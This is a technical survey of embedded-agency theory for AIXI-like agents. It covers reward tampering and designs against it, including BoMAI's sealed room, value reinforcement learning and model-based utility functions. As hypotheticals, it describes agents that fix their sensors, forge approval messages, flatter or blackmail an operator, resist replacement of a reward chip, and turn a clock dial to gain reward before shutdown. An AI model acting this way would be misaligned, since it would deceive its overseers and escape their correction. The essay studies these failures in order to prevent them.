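*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, so he is outside the world he acts on, and AIXI is a good model of agents like him. Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her. She has to reason about herself, and some of the danger she faces comes from processes inside her own head. Several researchers have tried to define a version of AIXI that is more like Emmy.

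In 2012, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, went furthest. They first let the environment hold the agent's code. At each step the agent proposes a program for its next self, and the environment returns the program it will actually run, which may be different. An outside computer of unlimited power still does the agent's thinking. In the final version, the environment does that as well, and the agent is only a set of bits $\pi_t$ within it. The designers choose the initial program, up to a maximum length, and its value is

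$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probability of the next set of bits, $\gamma_t$ is the discount, and $u$ is a utility function that scores the bits so far. The formula contains no actions or percepts, and whatever the agent does is part of how the bits change.

One example is set in a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart", and the utility $u$ is 1 as long as the heart survives. With a discount of $2^{-t}$, a program that keeps the heart intact with probability 0.9 at each step has a value of about 0.82, and one that does so with probability 0.5 has a value of 0.33. The better program may have to dodge moving patterns that would destroy the heart, but it doesn't need to represent $u$.

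Orseau and Ring thus remove the reward channel, and with it the question of which wire carries $r_k$. Designers must instead specify which bits $u$ depends on. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between agent and environment may blur as soon as the two interact, so $\pi_t$ is better understood as a window onto part of the world. The window may follow the drifting heart or cover the whole grid. They list "Who is the agent?" and the location of its boundary among the questions their framework makes it possible to discuss, but they don't answer them.

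Their paper also describes a problem with keeping the reward signal. If the environment can contain the agent's code, then for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as all others in every environment, even in the long run.

### Treating actions as data

A smaller change keeps the percepts the same and alters only the agent's beliefs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as part of the sequence it has to predict. Its programs output both actions and percepts, whereas AIXI's programs take the actions as input. Programs that predicted joint AIXI's actions well therefore gain weight.

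Suppose two programs have equal weight, and one gave the agent's latest action a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3. Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world, so it now favours the first program by three to one, before any percept arrives. AIXI would keep their weights equal.

This can go wrong in perhaps the simplest possible environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, there is nothing to observe, and the reward repeats the action. In hardware, that would be a wire from the agent's output to its reward input. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never settles on the right prediction. However long the sequence runs, there are always later steps at which the mixture gives the correct reward a probability clearly below 1. If that probability were 0.5 at ten such steps, the mixture's probability for the true rewards over those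 steps would be less than one in a thousand. As such steps accumulate, its probability for the whole sequence of true rewards goes to zero. AIXI's mixture, however, contains the copying rule as one of its hypotheses, so its probability for the true rewards never falls below a fixed positive value.

Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to one removes the failure. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. So in the copying world, the missing probability was semimeasure loss, not probability assigned to the wrong reward. An agent that interpreted this loss as a risk of death would keep seeing that risk, even though the copying world consists of a single wire.

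Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave. The harmful sequences are incomputable, and in the proof an adversary chooses them. An agent that chose its own actions might never produce one. The repair probably doesn't extend to noisy environments, though Wyeth and Hutter leave that open. Joint AIXI still receives its reward as part of a percept, and a builder still has to decide which physical quantity that reward is.

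### Agents that can appear in their own hypotheses

Joint AIXI runs into difficulty partly because AIXI is harder to compute than any program in its mixture, so no hypothesis can describe it exactly. MIRI researchers removed this obstacle with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. If all the hypotheses may use the oracle, an agent that uses it can be one of those hypotheses.

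Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this reflective AIXI, partly because an ordinary computer can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely. They say the agent's main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power, which leaves unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. It receives percepts just as AIXI does, and the theory takes the reward in them as given.

In July 2025, Wyeth combined the oracle with joint prediction. His self-reflective AIXI chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones as it predicts everything else. This handles the radioactive room. Suppose a job inside is worth 1 if the robot acts as it intends and 0 otherwise, and a job outside is worth 0.6. AIXI assumes it will act as it intends, so it goes in. If the robot has learned that half its attempts in such rooms go wrong, self-reflective AIXI values the job inside at 0.5 and stays out.

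The same caution can also keep an agent from a better outcome. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to swim to another island and is an excellent swimmer, but could also jump in and let itself sink. If reaching the other island has a value of 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0, an agent that has never jumped and thinks it only 50% likely that it would swim gives jumping an expected value of 0.5. It therefore stays where it is and never finds out whether it would swim. AIXI would jump, because it assumes that it will carry out its plan.

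Wyeth offered a theorem to limit this damage, stating that an agent will act nearly optimally if it is confident enough that it will keep choosing by the same rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken and doubts that it is true as stated. The paper also addresses interference only with actions, so corrupted rewards would enter the history as genuine ones.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on the same oracle. Its hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent, and the agent predicts its own actions and percepts together. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they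 betray each other. An agent playing against an identical copy can cooperate because it expects the copy to do the same.

Putting the agent into the universe in this sense means predicting the agent's actions. The universe program doesn't have to contain a memory cell or a cable, and the reward is still a number in the predicted sequence.

### Where the definitions run out

Some ordinary computer operations, most plainly copying, have no defined meaning for an agent of this kind. Suppose an engineer copies the robot's program and memory into a second robot at the end of cycle 100, so that the two share one history. In cycle 101 the original gets a reward of 1 and the copy gets 0. In cycle 100, the agent should have predicted a next reward of 1 if it continues as the original, 0 if it continues as the copy, and 0.5 on average if it counts both equally. If the rewards of both robots count towards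 its total, copying itself a thousand times might seem a very good way to increase that total. AIXI's formula adds up the rewards in a single history and has no term for a history that splits. The prisoner's dilemma with a copy doesn't resolve this, because it begins after the split, when each player already has its own percepts.

The choice of bridge matters in practice when a technician wants to replace the memory chip that holds the reward. On one hypothesis, the reward is whatever the chip in that slot contains, and on another it is whatever this particular chip contains. Both fit every past reward. If the program for the slot hypothesis is five bits shorter, the agent gives it odds of 32 to 1, which depend more on the programming language than on anything the robot has experienced. An agent that believed the reward was tied to the particular chip would expect its future rewards to depend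 on what happens to that chip after its removal, and might resist the replacement. If it allowed the replacement, the first reward afterward would correct its belief.

Edited memory raises the question of which link is the percept all over again, this time for the past. Take the agent with two levers and two programs. It pressed left and got a reward of 1, which eliminated program Q. Now somebody changes the stored reward to 0. An agent that recalculates its beliefs from the full record in every cycle will bring back Q, drop the true program P, and press right. An agent that stored only the updated weights will carry on pressing left. Both are correct implementations of the same formula. The formula assumes that the record of past percepts and the percepts themselves are the same thing, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. (The edit brings the agent no reward in either case,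 since AIXI plans only for rewards still to come.)

An agent does not always need a correct model of itself to choose well, as a change of clock speed shows. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.5 per one-second cycle, and its builder will switch it off for good in an hour. It can expect a total reward of 1,800. If it doubles its clock speed, so that each cycle takes half a second and still brings 0.5, it can expect 3,600. AIXI cannot represent the fact that its own computer is running faster. But it can learn that after somebody turns a certain dial, everything else appears to run at half speed and the shutdown comes after twice as many cycles, and this prediction is enough for it to turn the dial.

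If the builder keeps the cycle at one second, doubling the clock speed gives an approximation of AIXI twice as many steps of computation for each decision, which may improve its choices and raise its rewards. An approximation that follows AIXI's formula closely has no reason to expect this improvement, because it plans as if all its later choices were already the best ones.

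## Designs that protect the reward channel or replace it

A robot that can learn how a clock dial works can also learn how its reward cell works, and AIXI's formula gives it no reason to leave the cell alone. Some designers keep the reward signal and try to make tampering useless to the agent. Others drop the signal and have the agent score the future with a utility function. Both groups still face some form of the four choices in the example of Hutter's robot: the source of the reward, its code and timing, its physical path, and the boundary between agent and environment.

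### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues kept the reward signal in their 2021 design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), and tried to give the agent no reason to affect the outside world. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI plans only for the rewards of the current episode.

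To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The computer fills in a reward of 0 and an empty observation for every remaining step. Anything the operator then does outside on BoMAI's advice comes too late to affect the rewards BoMAI was planning for. If ten steps remain and BoMAI expects 0.5 in each, an open door costs it 5. (With negative rewards, a BoMAI that expected bad marks would gain by driving the operator out.)

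Cohen and colleagues also sketch the building, which puts the operator in a glass box inside two concrete boxes. Near-vacuums separate the layers, and a Faraday cage around the outside blocks radio signals. The computer sits in the wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but cannot take the machine apart. They think a nation or a large company could afford the building.

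In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions. The mentor takes over with probability

$$p = \min\{1,\ \eta\cdot \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information BoMAI expects to gain from such an episode, about the world and about how the mentor acts, and $\eta$ is a constant. With $\eta = 2$, an expected gain of 0.3 gives the mentor a 60% chance of taking over, and a gain of 0.01 gives 2%.

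BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that if you square the probability that the mentor controls each episode, the squares have a finite expected sum. The probability therefore cannot stay at 10%, because adding 0.01 per episode would make the sum grow without limit. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided that its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. They expect it to do far better than any person, but present this as speculation.

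### Rewards that stay in memory

The room doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rewards stay in the computer's memory after the operator leaves. BoMAI might model its reward as the stored number and try to persuade the operator to do something that would later change that number. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this hypothesis fits every past reward, just as the near hypothesis did with the magic box.

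Cohen and colleagues deal with this through BoMAI's prior. Each environment hypothesis is a program with two work tapes, one limited in length and one unlimited, but the program cannot move along the unlimited tape during an episode. The program can print rewards only during an episode, so a hypothesis in which the reward depends on later events in the outside world has to compute those events in advance on the limited tape. A hypothesis in which the reward is the number the operator types can wait to simulate the outside world until the episode ends, when the program can move along the unlimited tape again.

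The prior multiplies a program's weight by $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for every extra cell of memory the program uses during episodes. With $\beta = 0.5$, thirty extra cells make the program's initial weight about a billion times smaller.

BoMAI also plans with only its most probable hypothesis, whereas AIXI averages over all of them. In the example of the card in front of the camera, an agent that gave the near hypothesis a probability of 1/9 found the test worthwhile, but an agent that plans only with its most probable hypothesis sees no gain in testing another one.

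A hypothesis is benign if its rewards match some real-world quantity that does not depend on what the episode's actions cause outside the room. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the penalty becomes more severe ($\beta$ approaches 0), the probability that BoMAI uses only benign hypotheses from some episode onward approaches 1, but they don't identify that episode. They argue informally that the danger before then is small, because BoMAI should learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans for it.

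A severe penalty probably slows learning. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and the true hypothesis needs thirty more cells than a crude one. Other things being equal, the true hypothesis starts with a weight $10^{60}$ times smaller. If each episode's percepts favour it by ten to one, it overtakes the crude one only after sixty episodes.

### The assumption about memory

The theorem depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption: any hypothesis that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than the true one. The reasoning is that tracking the room and the outside world takes more memory than tracking the room alone.

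To see whether bigger environments need bigger models, they looked at the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of small test problems for reinforcement learning. For each of ten problems, they chose the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median, and compared the width of its largest layer with the number of variables in the problem. The network for a pendulum with three variables had a width of 8. The networks for two versions of a two-legged walker, with 24 variables each, had widths of 400 and 1,600.

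This is weak support, and Cohen and colleagues claim only that the assumption can be tested. The programmers chose those widths and may have made the networks wider than necessary, and the networks had to choose good actions rather than predict a world. Cohen and colleagues propose a better test, which would add variables to an environment and measure how much more memory an agent needs to model it.

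A leaderboard also can't rule out that a rival hypothesis could save memory by modelling some actions inaccurately, then use that memory to model the outside world. The rival only has to be right about the actions BoMAI does take, while the true hypothesis has to be right about every action BoMAI could take. The assumption excludes such a rival without giving a reason why it couldn't exist.

### What the sealed room costs

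BoMAI can only exchange text with a person, on tasks that the person can judge before leaving the room, so it cannot do physical tasks such as tidying a house. The room also does not protect the source of the reward, because the operator and the keyboard are both inside it. BoMAI still has an incentive to flatter the operator into typing a 1, and a convincing wrong answer gets the same reward as a correct one.

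Cohen and colleagues reply that this failure isn't dangerous, so people can tinker until the system works. If a proposal turns out to be faulty, the operators can study it and ask in the next episode for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. Cohen and colleagues also suggest putting two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, with both losing if the door opens early.

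Another variant of BoMAI has no reward and is scored on the operator's forecasts instead. At the end of each episode, BoMAI receives a description of a possible event and the probability the operator gives it. Its score is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what actually happened. If the event occurs, the score is −0.22 if the operator gave it 80% and −0.69 if the operator gave it 50%, so BoMAI scores higher by informing the operator well. Without the sealed room, it would score higher still by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

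"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats blackmail as a more serious concern. BoMAI has no interest in the outside world, so it could threaten to damage that world unless the operator types a high reward. But BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after the episode ends.

BoMAI leaves all four choices in place. The operator is still the source. The code must now make 0 the lowest reward, and the timing must fit everything into one episode. The physical path is now behind concrete, and the builder must defend a second boundary, between the room and the rest of the world. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

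### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) keeps the reward signal but changes how the agent uses it. The agent assumes that a person or program, called the principal, has a utility function $u^*$ over states of the world and reports its value as a reward. The agent uses the reward only as evidence to learn $u^*$, and tries to maximize $u^*$ instead of the reward itself.

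The sensor may change the number before it reaches the agent, as the short-circuited sensor did in the shower example. In state $s$, the agent receives $r = d_s(u^*(s))$, where $d_s$ plays the same role as the earlier corruption function. An uncorrupted sensor leaves the number unchanged.

Treating reward as evidence does not by itself stop tampering. An agent that scores each future by the utility function it will believe in afterwards assigns the same values as an ordinary reward maximiser. If it receives a 1, it keeps only the utility functions that give the current state a 1, and so concludes that the state is worth 1.

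Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict which actions the agent may take. The agent has two ways to predict its next reward. One, $B(r\mid s)$, is its ordinary prediction of what the sensor will deliver in state $s$. The other, $C(r\mid s)$, comes from its beliefs about $u^*$: it is the total probability of the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. The agent may take an action only if

$$B(r\mid s) = C(r\mid s)$$

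for every reward and every state the action could lead to. When the sensor is honest, the two predictions should agree. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, it is certain of a 1 by the first prediction and usually not by the second.

The principle comes from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, who studied agents that already have values while they are learning new ones, and may therefore try to steer what they learn. Everitt and Hutter explain it with a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change how likely you think it is that there is milk, although seeing the milk should. An agent that tampers is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes. They prove that, under the restriction, the value of an action is

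$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The received reward $r$ no longer appears. The agent scores states by its present beliefs about $u^*$, so it gains nothing by planning to change the evidence.

### Losing at chess on purpose

In one worked case, a chess agent can move to a neutral position or lose the game, and it can also set its sensor to any rule. It considers two utility functions, both of which give the neutral position 0. A loss is worth −1 under $u_1$, the true function, and 1 under $u_2$. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to $u_1$ and 1/3 to $u_2$.

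| Plan | Value without the restriction | Allowed? | Value with the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | yes | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1/3 | yes | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | no | – |

Without the restriction, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 for a lost game is possible only under $u_2$, so the agent expects to become certain that losing was the goal. The restriction forbids this because fixing the sensor makes a reward of 1 certain, while the agent's beliefs about $u^*$ give that reward a probability of only 1/3.

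Everitt and Hutter add that the agent would also pass the test if it fixed its sensor at 0 or made it swap 1 and −1. By their own definition, both pass only in the neutral position. After a loss, a swapped sensor would deliver a 1 with probability 2/3, again not the required 1/3. The slip doesn't affect their conclusion, but the restriction still permits some tampering. In the neutral position the agent expects a 0 anyway, so it may fix its sensor at 0 and learn nothing from then on. Everitt and Hutter expect it to do this rarely, since tampering takes effort and brings no benefit.

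They also ran a small experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor settings (honest, reversed in sign, fixed at −3 or fixed at 3). An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor fixed at 3. The restricted agent chose among the permitted states, which in most versions of the experiment were only those with honest sensors. Both agents could go directly to any state. The reward predictions were derived from a belief over the same ten utility functions, so the two predictions were bound to agree wherever the sensor was honest, whereas getting them to agree is the hard part in a real robot.

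### Where the two predictions come from

Everitt and Hutter suggest making the predictions agree by starting from a few states in which the designers know that the sensor is accurate. In each of these states, the probability the agent gives to each reward must equal the combined probability of the utility functions that predict it. Each reward level gives one equation per state, and solving the equations gives the agent's belief over utility functions. With seven reward levels and ten utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The number of states needed is at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of reward levels, so a million utility functions and 256 levels would need at least about 3,900 states.

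The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave to later work the case of longer lives and the question of whether approximate agreement would be enough. They chose not to build an agent that maximises the last formula at every step with its current beliefs, because it would expect its later beliefs, and hence its later goals, to differ from its present ones, and so would try to avoid learning.

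A utility function can also value the sensor reading itself. One of Everitt and Hutter's examples gives each state the value $d_s(u'(s))$ for some function $u'$, which is the number the sensor delivers. This is the near hypothesis expressed as a goal, and no observed reward can rule it out. The exact restriction still forbids fixing the sensor at 1 as long as some rival utility function with positive weight disagrees, but an approximate version might allow it. Everitt and Hutter suggest that functions that value the sensor reading may start with too little weight to matter.

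Value reinforcement learning replaces physical protection of the path with a rule about beliefs. It does not make the source more reliable, because the principal still has to see the true state and report its utility correctly. If a teacher approves of clothes pushed under the bed, the number is already wrong when it reaches the sensor. The code matters more than before, because a reward of 0.5 now means that the state is worth 0.5. A builder who adds 100 to every reward, as in Tiger, therefore also has to add 100 to every candidate utility function.

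### A pool of utility functions

Daniel Dewey had already proposed learning a utility function in *Learning What to Value* (2011), without singling out any part of the input as reward. He argued that a reward maximiser's goal doesn't match human goals and gave the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead. A rule assigns each function $U$ a probability that depends on the agent's whole history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent values a history at

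$$\sum_{U} P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

An entry on LessWrong, *Value learning*, compares the result to AIXI, with uncertainty about the goal added to uncertainty about the world.

Suppose a drone has to fetch a sandwich from the kitchen, where it always succeeds, or from a shop across town, where it succeeds 60% of the time. It doesn't know which one its owner wants and gives each a probability of 1/2. If it flies to the kitchen without asking, its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks first, its expected utility is $0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0.6 = 0.8$. Uncertainty about the goal therefore gives it a reason to ask.

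The drone could also write the owner's answer itself. If the rule $P(U\mid h)$ accepts any message that says "kitchen", forging one brings an expected utility of 1, so the drone forges it. If the rule ignores messages the drone caused, a forgery is worth nothing.

*Value learners and wireheading*, also on LessWrong, argues that such an agent does not wirehead in the traditional sense, because the update to its utility function is an abstract process, not a physical one. This holds for edits to the stored probabilities, since the agent judges the result by the original rule. But it protects the agent against forged evidence only if the rule can distinguish forged evidence from real evidence. Armstrong claims to have fully solved the problem of manipulated learning for agents that hold probabilities over utility functions, as Dewey's do. His principle rules out the drone's forgery because the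 drone would know, before writing the message, which way its belief would move.

Critics objected that Dewey's agents are still reinforcement learners. If designers may program the reward function freely, and even supply false memories, a reinforcement learner can respond to its inputs exactly as one of these agents would. The objection has some force as a point about behaviour, but it matters to a builder whether the score comes from a rule inside the program or from a wire that somebody can reach.

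Dewey's design replaces the reward wire and the reward code with a rule for which observations count as evidence for which goals. The designers have to write that rule before the agent has observed anything. Everitt and Hutter list the proposal among several they find speculative or vague.

### Utility from a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then compute utility from that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their condition rather than what he currently sees, and a delusion that hid their condition from him would make it harder to look after them.

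If $q$ is the most probable model and $z$ a possible history of its internal states, the utility of a history $h$ is

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

In one of two worked examples, a hidden variable $s$ is either true or false and takes a new random value every four steps. The agent sees a reading $o$, which equals $s$ unless the agent throws a switch and sets the reading itself. At each step the agent predicts the next value of $s$, and a correct prediction has a utility of 1. With the switch off, the agent knows the next value in three steps out of four and has to guess in the fourth, so its utility averages 0.875. With the switch on, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the switch off.

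Hibbard notes that the examples are not a general proof. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model has no further need to observe, so it has no reason to protect its sensors. He does prove that an agent of this kind won't rewrite its own utility function, because it judges the rewrite by its current function. The proof assumes that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program, so it doesn't cover a robot whose memory could be altered by radiation or engineers.

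### Finding the tidy room in the model

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model of the environment. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the function in terms of a finished model. If they know nothing about it, they cannot write the function. For the physical world, which they know only partly, they supply a description, and the agent looks for something in its model that matches. To make an agent care about John Smith's health, they might supply his name, his address, photographs and recordings.

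The search can fail because nothing in the model fits the description or because several things do. If nothing fits, according to Hibbard, the agent either stops working or keeps learning to try to find a match. He assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write good descriptions.

A wrong match is worse than no match, because the agent keeps running. The description in Hibbard's example, "the environment variable that is observed", matches $s$. But $s$ and $o$ are equal whenever the switch is off. If the description had matched $o$, the agent could make a guess, throw the switch and set the reading to match its guess.

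| The description matches | Average utility, honest reading | Average utility, switch on |
|---|---|---|
| the hidden variable $s$ | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| the reading $o$ | 0.875 | 1 |

The description identifies $s$ only because Hibbard counts $o$ as part of the agent and $s$ as part of the environment. Whether the agent tampers therefore depends on the boundary between agent and environment, which he draws by hand.

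The model that Hutter's robot learns has unlabelled variables. Suppose its designers use a hundred photographs to show the robot what a tidy room is. The state of the floor fits all of them, but so does the image on the camera chip, which may fit better. A robot that settled on the image would get the most utility from a photograph of a tidy room taped to its lens. Adding pictures from other angles does not help if they all come through the camera. The designers could add examples in which the room is messy but a photograph of a tidy room covers the lens, and label them "untidy", but this would help only against tricks they had thought of.

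Hibbard notes that the match may also change, because an agent that keeps learning may attach the same description to a different part of a later model. For example, a robot that comes to describe its surroundings as molecules instead of furniture has to work out again which part of its model corresponds to the tidy room. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the utility function therefore has to depend on the entire history, as the model does.

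The difficulty is greater for AIXI. Hibbard's agent has one model, but AIXI has a mixture of all programs, and each would need its own match. A program can predict percepts perfectly without containing anything a person would recognise as a room. If the designers gave every future under such a program the same utility, the program would no longer influence the agent's choices, even if it predicted danger. Cohen and colleagues treat BoMAI's world models as black boxes for the same reason, and a reward that the operator types works with any of them.

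Everitt and Hutter describe a cleaner case, in which the designers can separate the condition of the sensor from the rest of the state. A utility function that depends only on the rest gives the agent no reason to alter the sensor. They also prove that the incentive to tamper is small if sensor settings can change the utility by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. In a footnote, they report Hibbard's comment that his functions are different in spirit from these, and reply that a similar argument seems to protect both. Either version requires someone to identify which part of the learned state represents the sensor, which Everitt and Hutter warn may be very hard in something like a neural network.

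Model-based utility removes both the reward channel and the number that had to fit into it. Utility now comes from a description and an algorithm that matches it to the agent's model of the environment. The physical path from the environment still exists because the agent needs its sensors to keep the model accurate, but the agent has a reason to protect those sensors as long as the match is correct.

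### Agents that seek only knowledge

A knowledge-seeking agent needs no description of the world, because it computes its utility from its own beliefs. In the version Hibbard summarises, the utility of a history at a fixed final step is the negative of the probability the agent initially assigned to that history. Suppose one action leads to a percept the agent is sure of, and another leads to one of four equally likely percepts. The expected utilities are −1 and −0.25, so the agent chooses the second action.

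This removes the source of reward, along with the code and the wire. The builder still has to specify where percepts enter the program, because the agent looks for surprises there. Hibbard sets these agents aside because he wants an approach that works for many human goals.

BoMAI uses part of this idea by letting a mentor take over based on how much it expects to learn. The rest of the time, it acts to maximize the operator's reward. A builder can therefore use curiosity to direct exploration without making it the agent's goal.

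### AIXI with a utility function

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over entire histories of actions and percepts. The percepts may or may not include a reward. They do this partly because a utility function that users can specify may help make AI systems safe. They say the framework covers knowledge-seeking agents and earlier proposals by Hibbard.

This much freedom lets a designer specify a goal that has no optimal policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, at any step $t$, for a utility of $1-1/t$, and gets nothing if it never presses. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9, and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever is worth 0, so no policy is optimal. Discounting removes the problem. If the utility is instead $0.9^t(1-1/t)$, the best time to press is step 4, for a utility of about 0.49.

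Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous. Continuity means that the utilities of two histories must converge as the histories agree for longer, whatever happens afterwards. The button's utility function is not continuous, because a history in which the agent waits a million steps and then presses is worth almost 1, while one in which it never presses is worth 0. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, because discounting shrinks the contribution of the remote future toward zero.

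If the designers read missing probability as death, they also have to assign a utility to histories that stop. Rewards after the end no longer default to 0, and adding the same constant to every utility, including those of stopped histories, doesn't change the agent's choices. But the designers can't assign 1 to surviving forever and 0 to stopping at any time, however late, and keep the existence theorem's guarantee, because that utility function isn't continuous.

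The computability result is more modest. Wyeth and Hutter consider utility functions that are continuous, never negative, and lower semicomputable, which means that a program can compute a series of lower bounds that approach the true value. If the agent also assigns missing probability its worst-case value, the value of the best policy is lower semicomputable too. The agent still cannot be sure which action is better, because the bounds don't indicate how far they are from the true values. If the current bounds for two actions are 0.6 and 0.5, the second action may still have the higher value. If missing probability is instead interpreted as death, the value of the best policy can fail to be lower semicomputable when rewards are negative.

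They add that the result does not directly improve what was already known about approximating AIXI. A weaker property, in which the estimates may go down as well as up, is enough for that purpose. It can help to show that AIXI*tl* approaches AIXI, depending on how strong its proof system is. They describe their analysis as exploratory and not very deep.

None of these theorems determines which utility function a builder should choose. If the function scores pictures of a tidy room, the robot can satisfy it with a photograph, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent did with its delusion box. The function also covers actions, so the designers could give a low utility to any history in which the robot reaches for its own lens, but they would have to list every such movement in advance. If the function instead uses the state of the room inferred from the history, as Hibbard proposes, the designers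 again have to find the room in a learned model.
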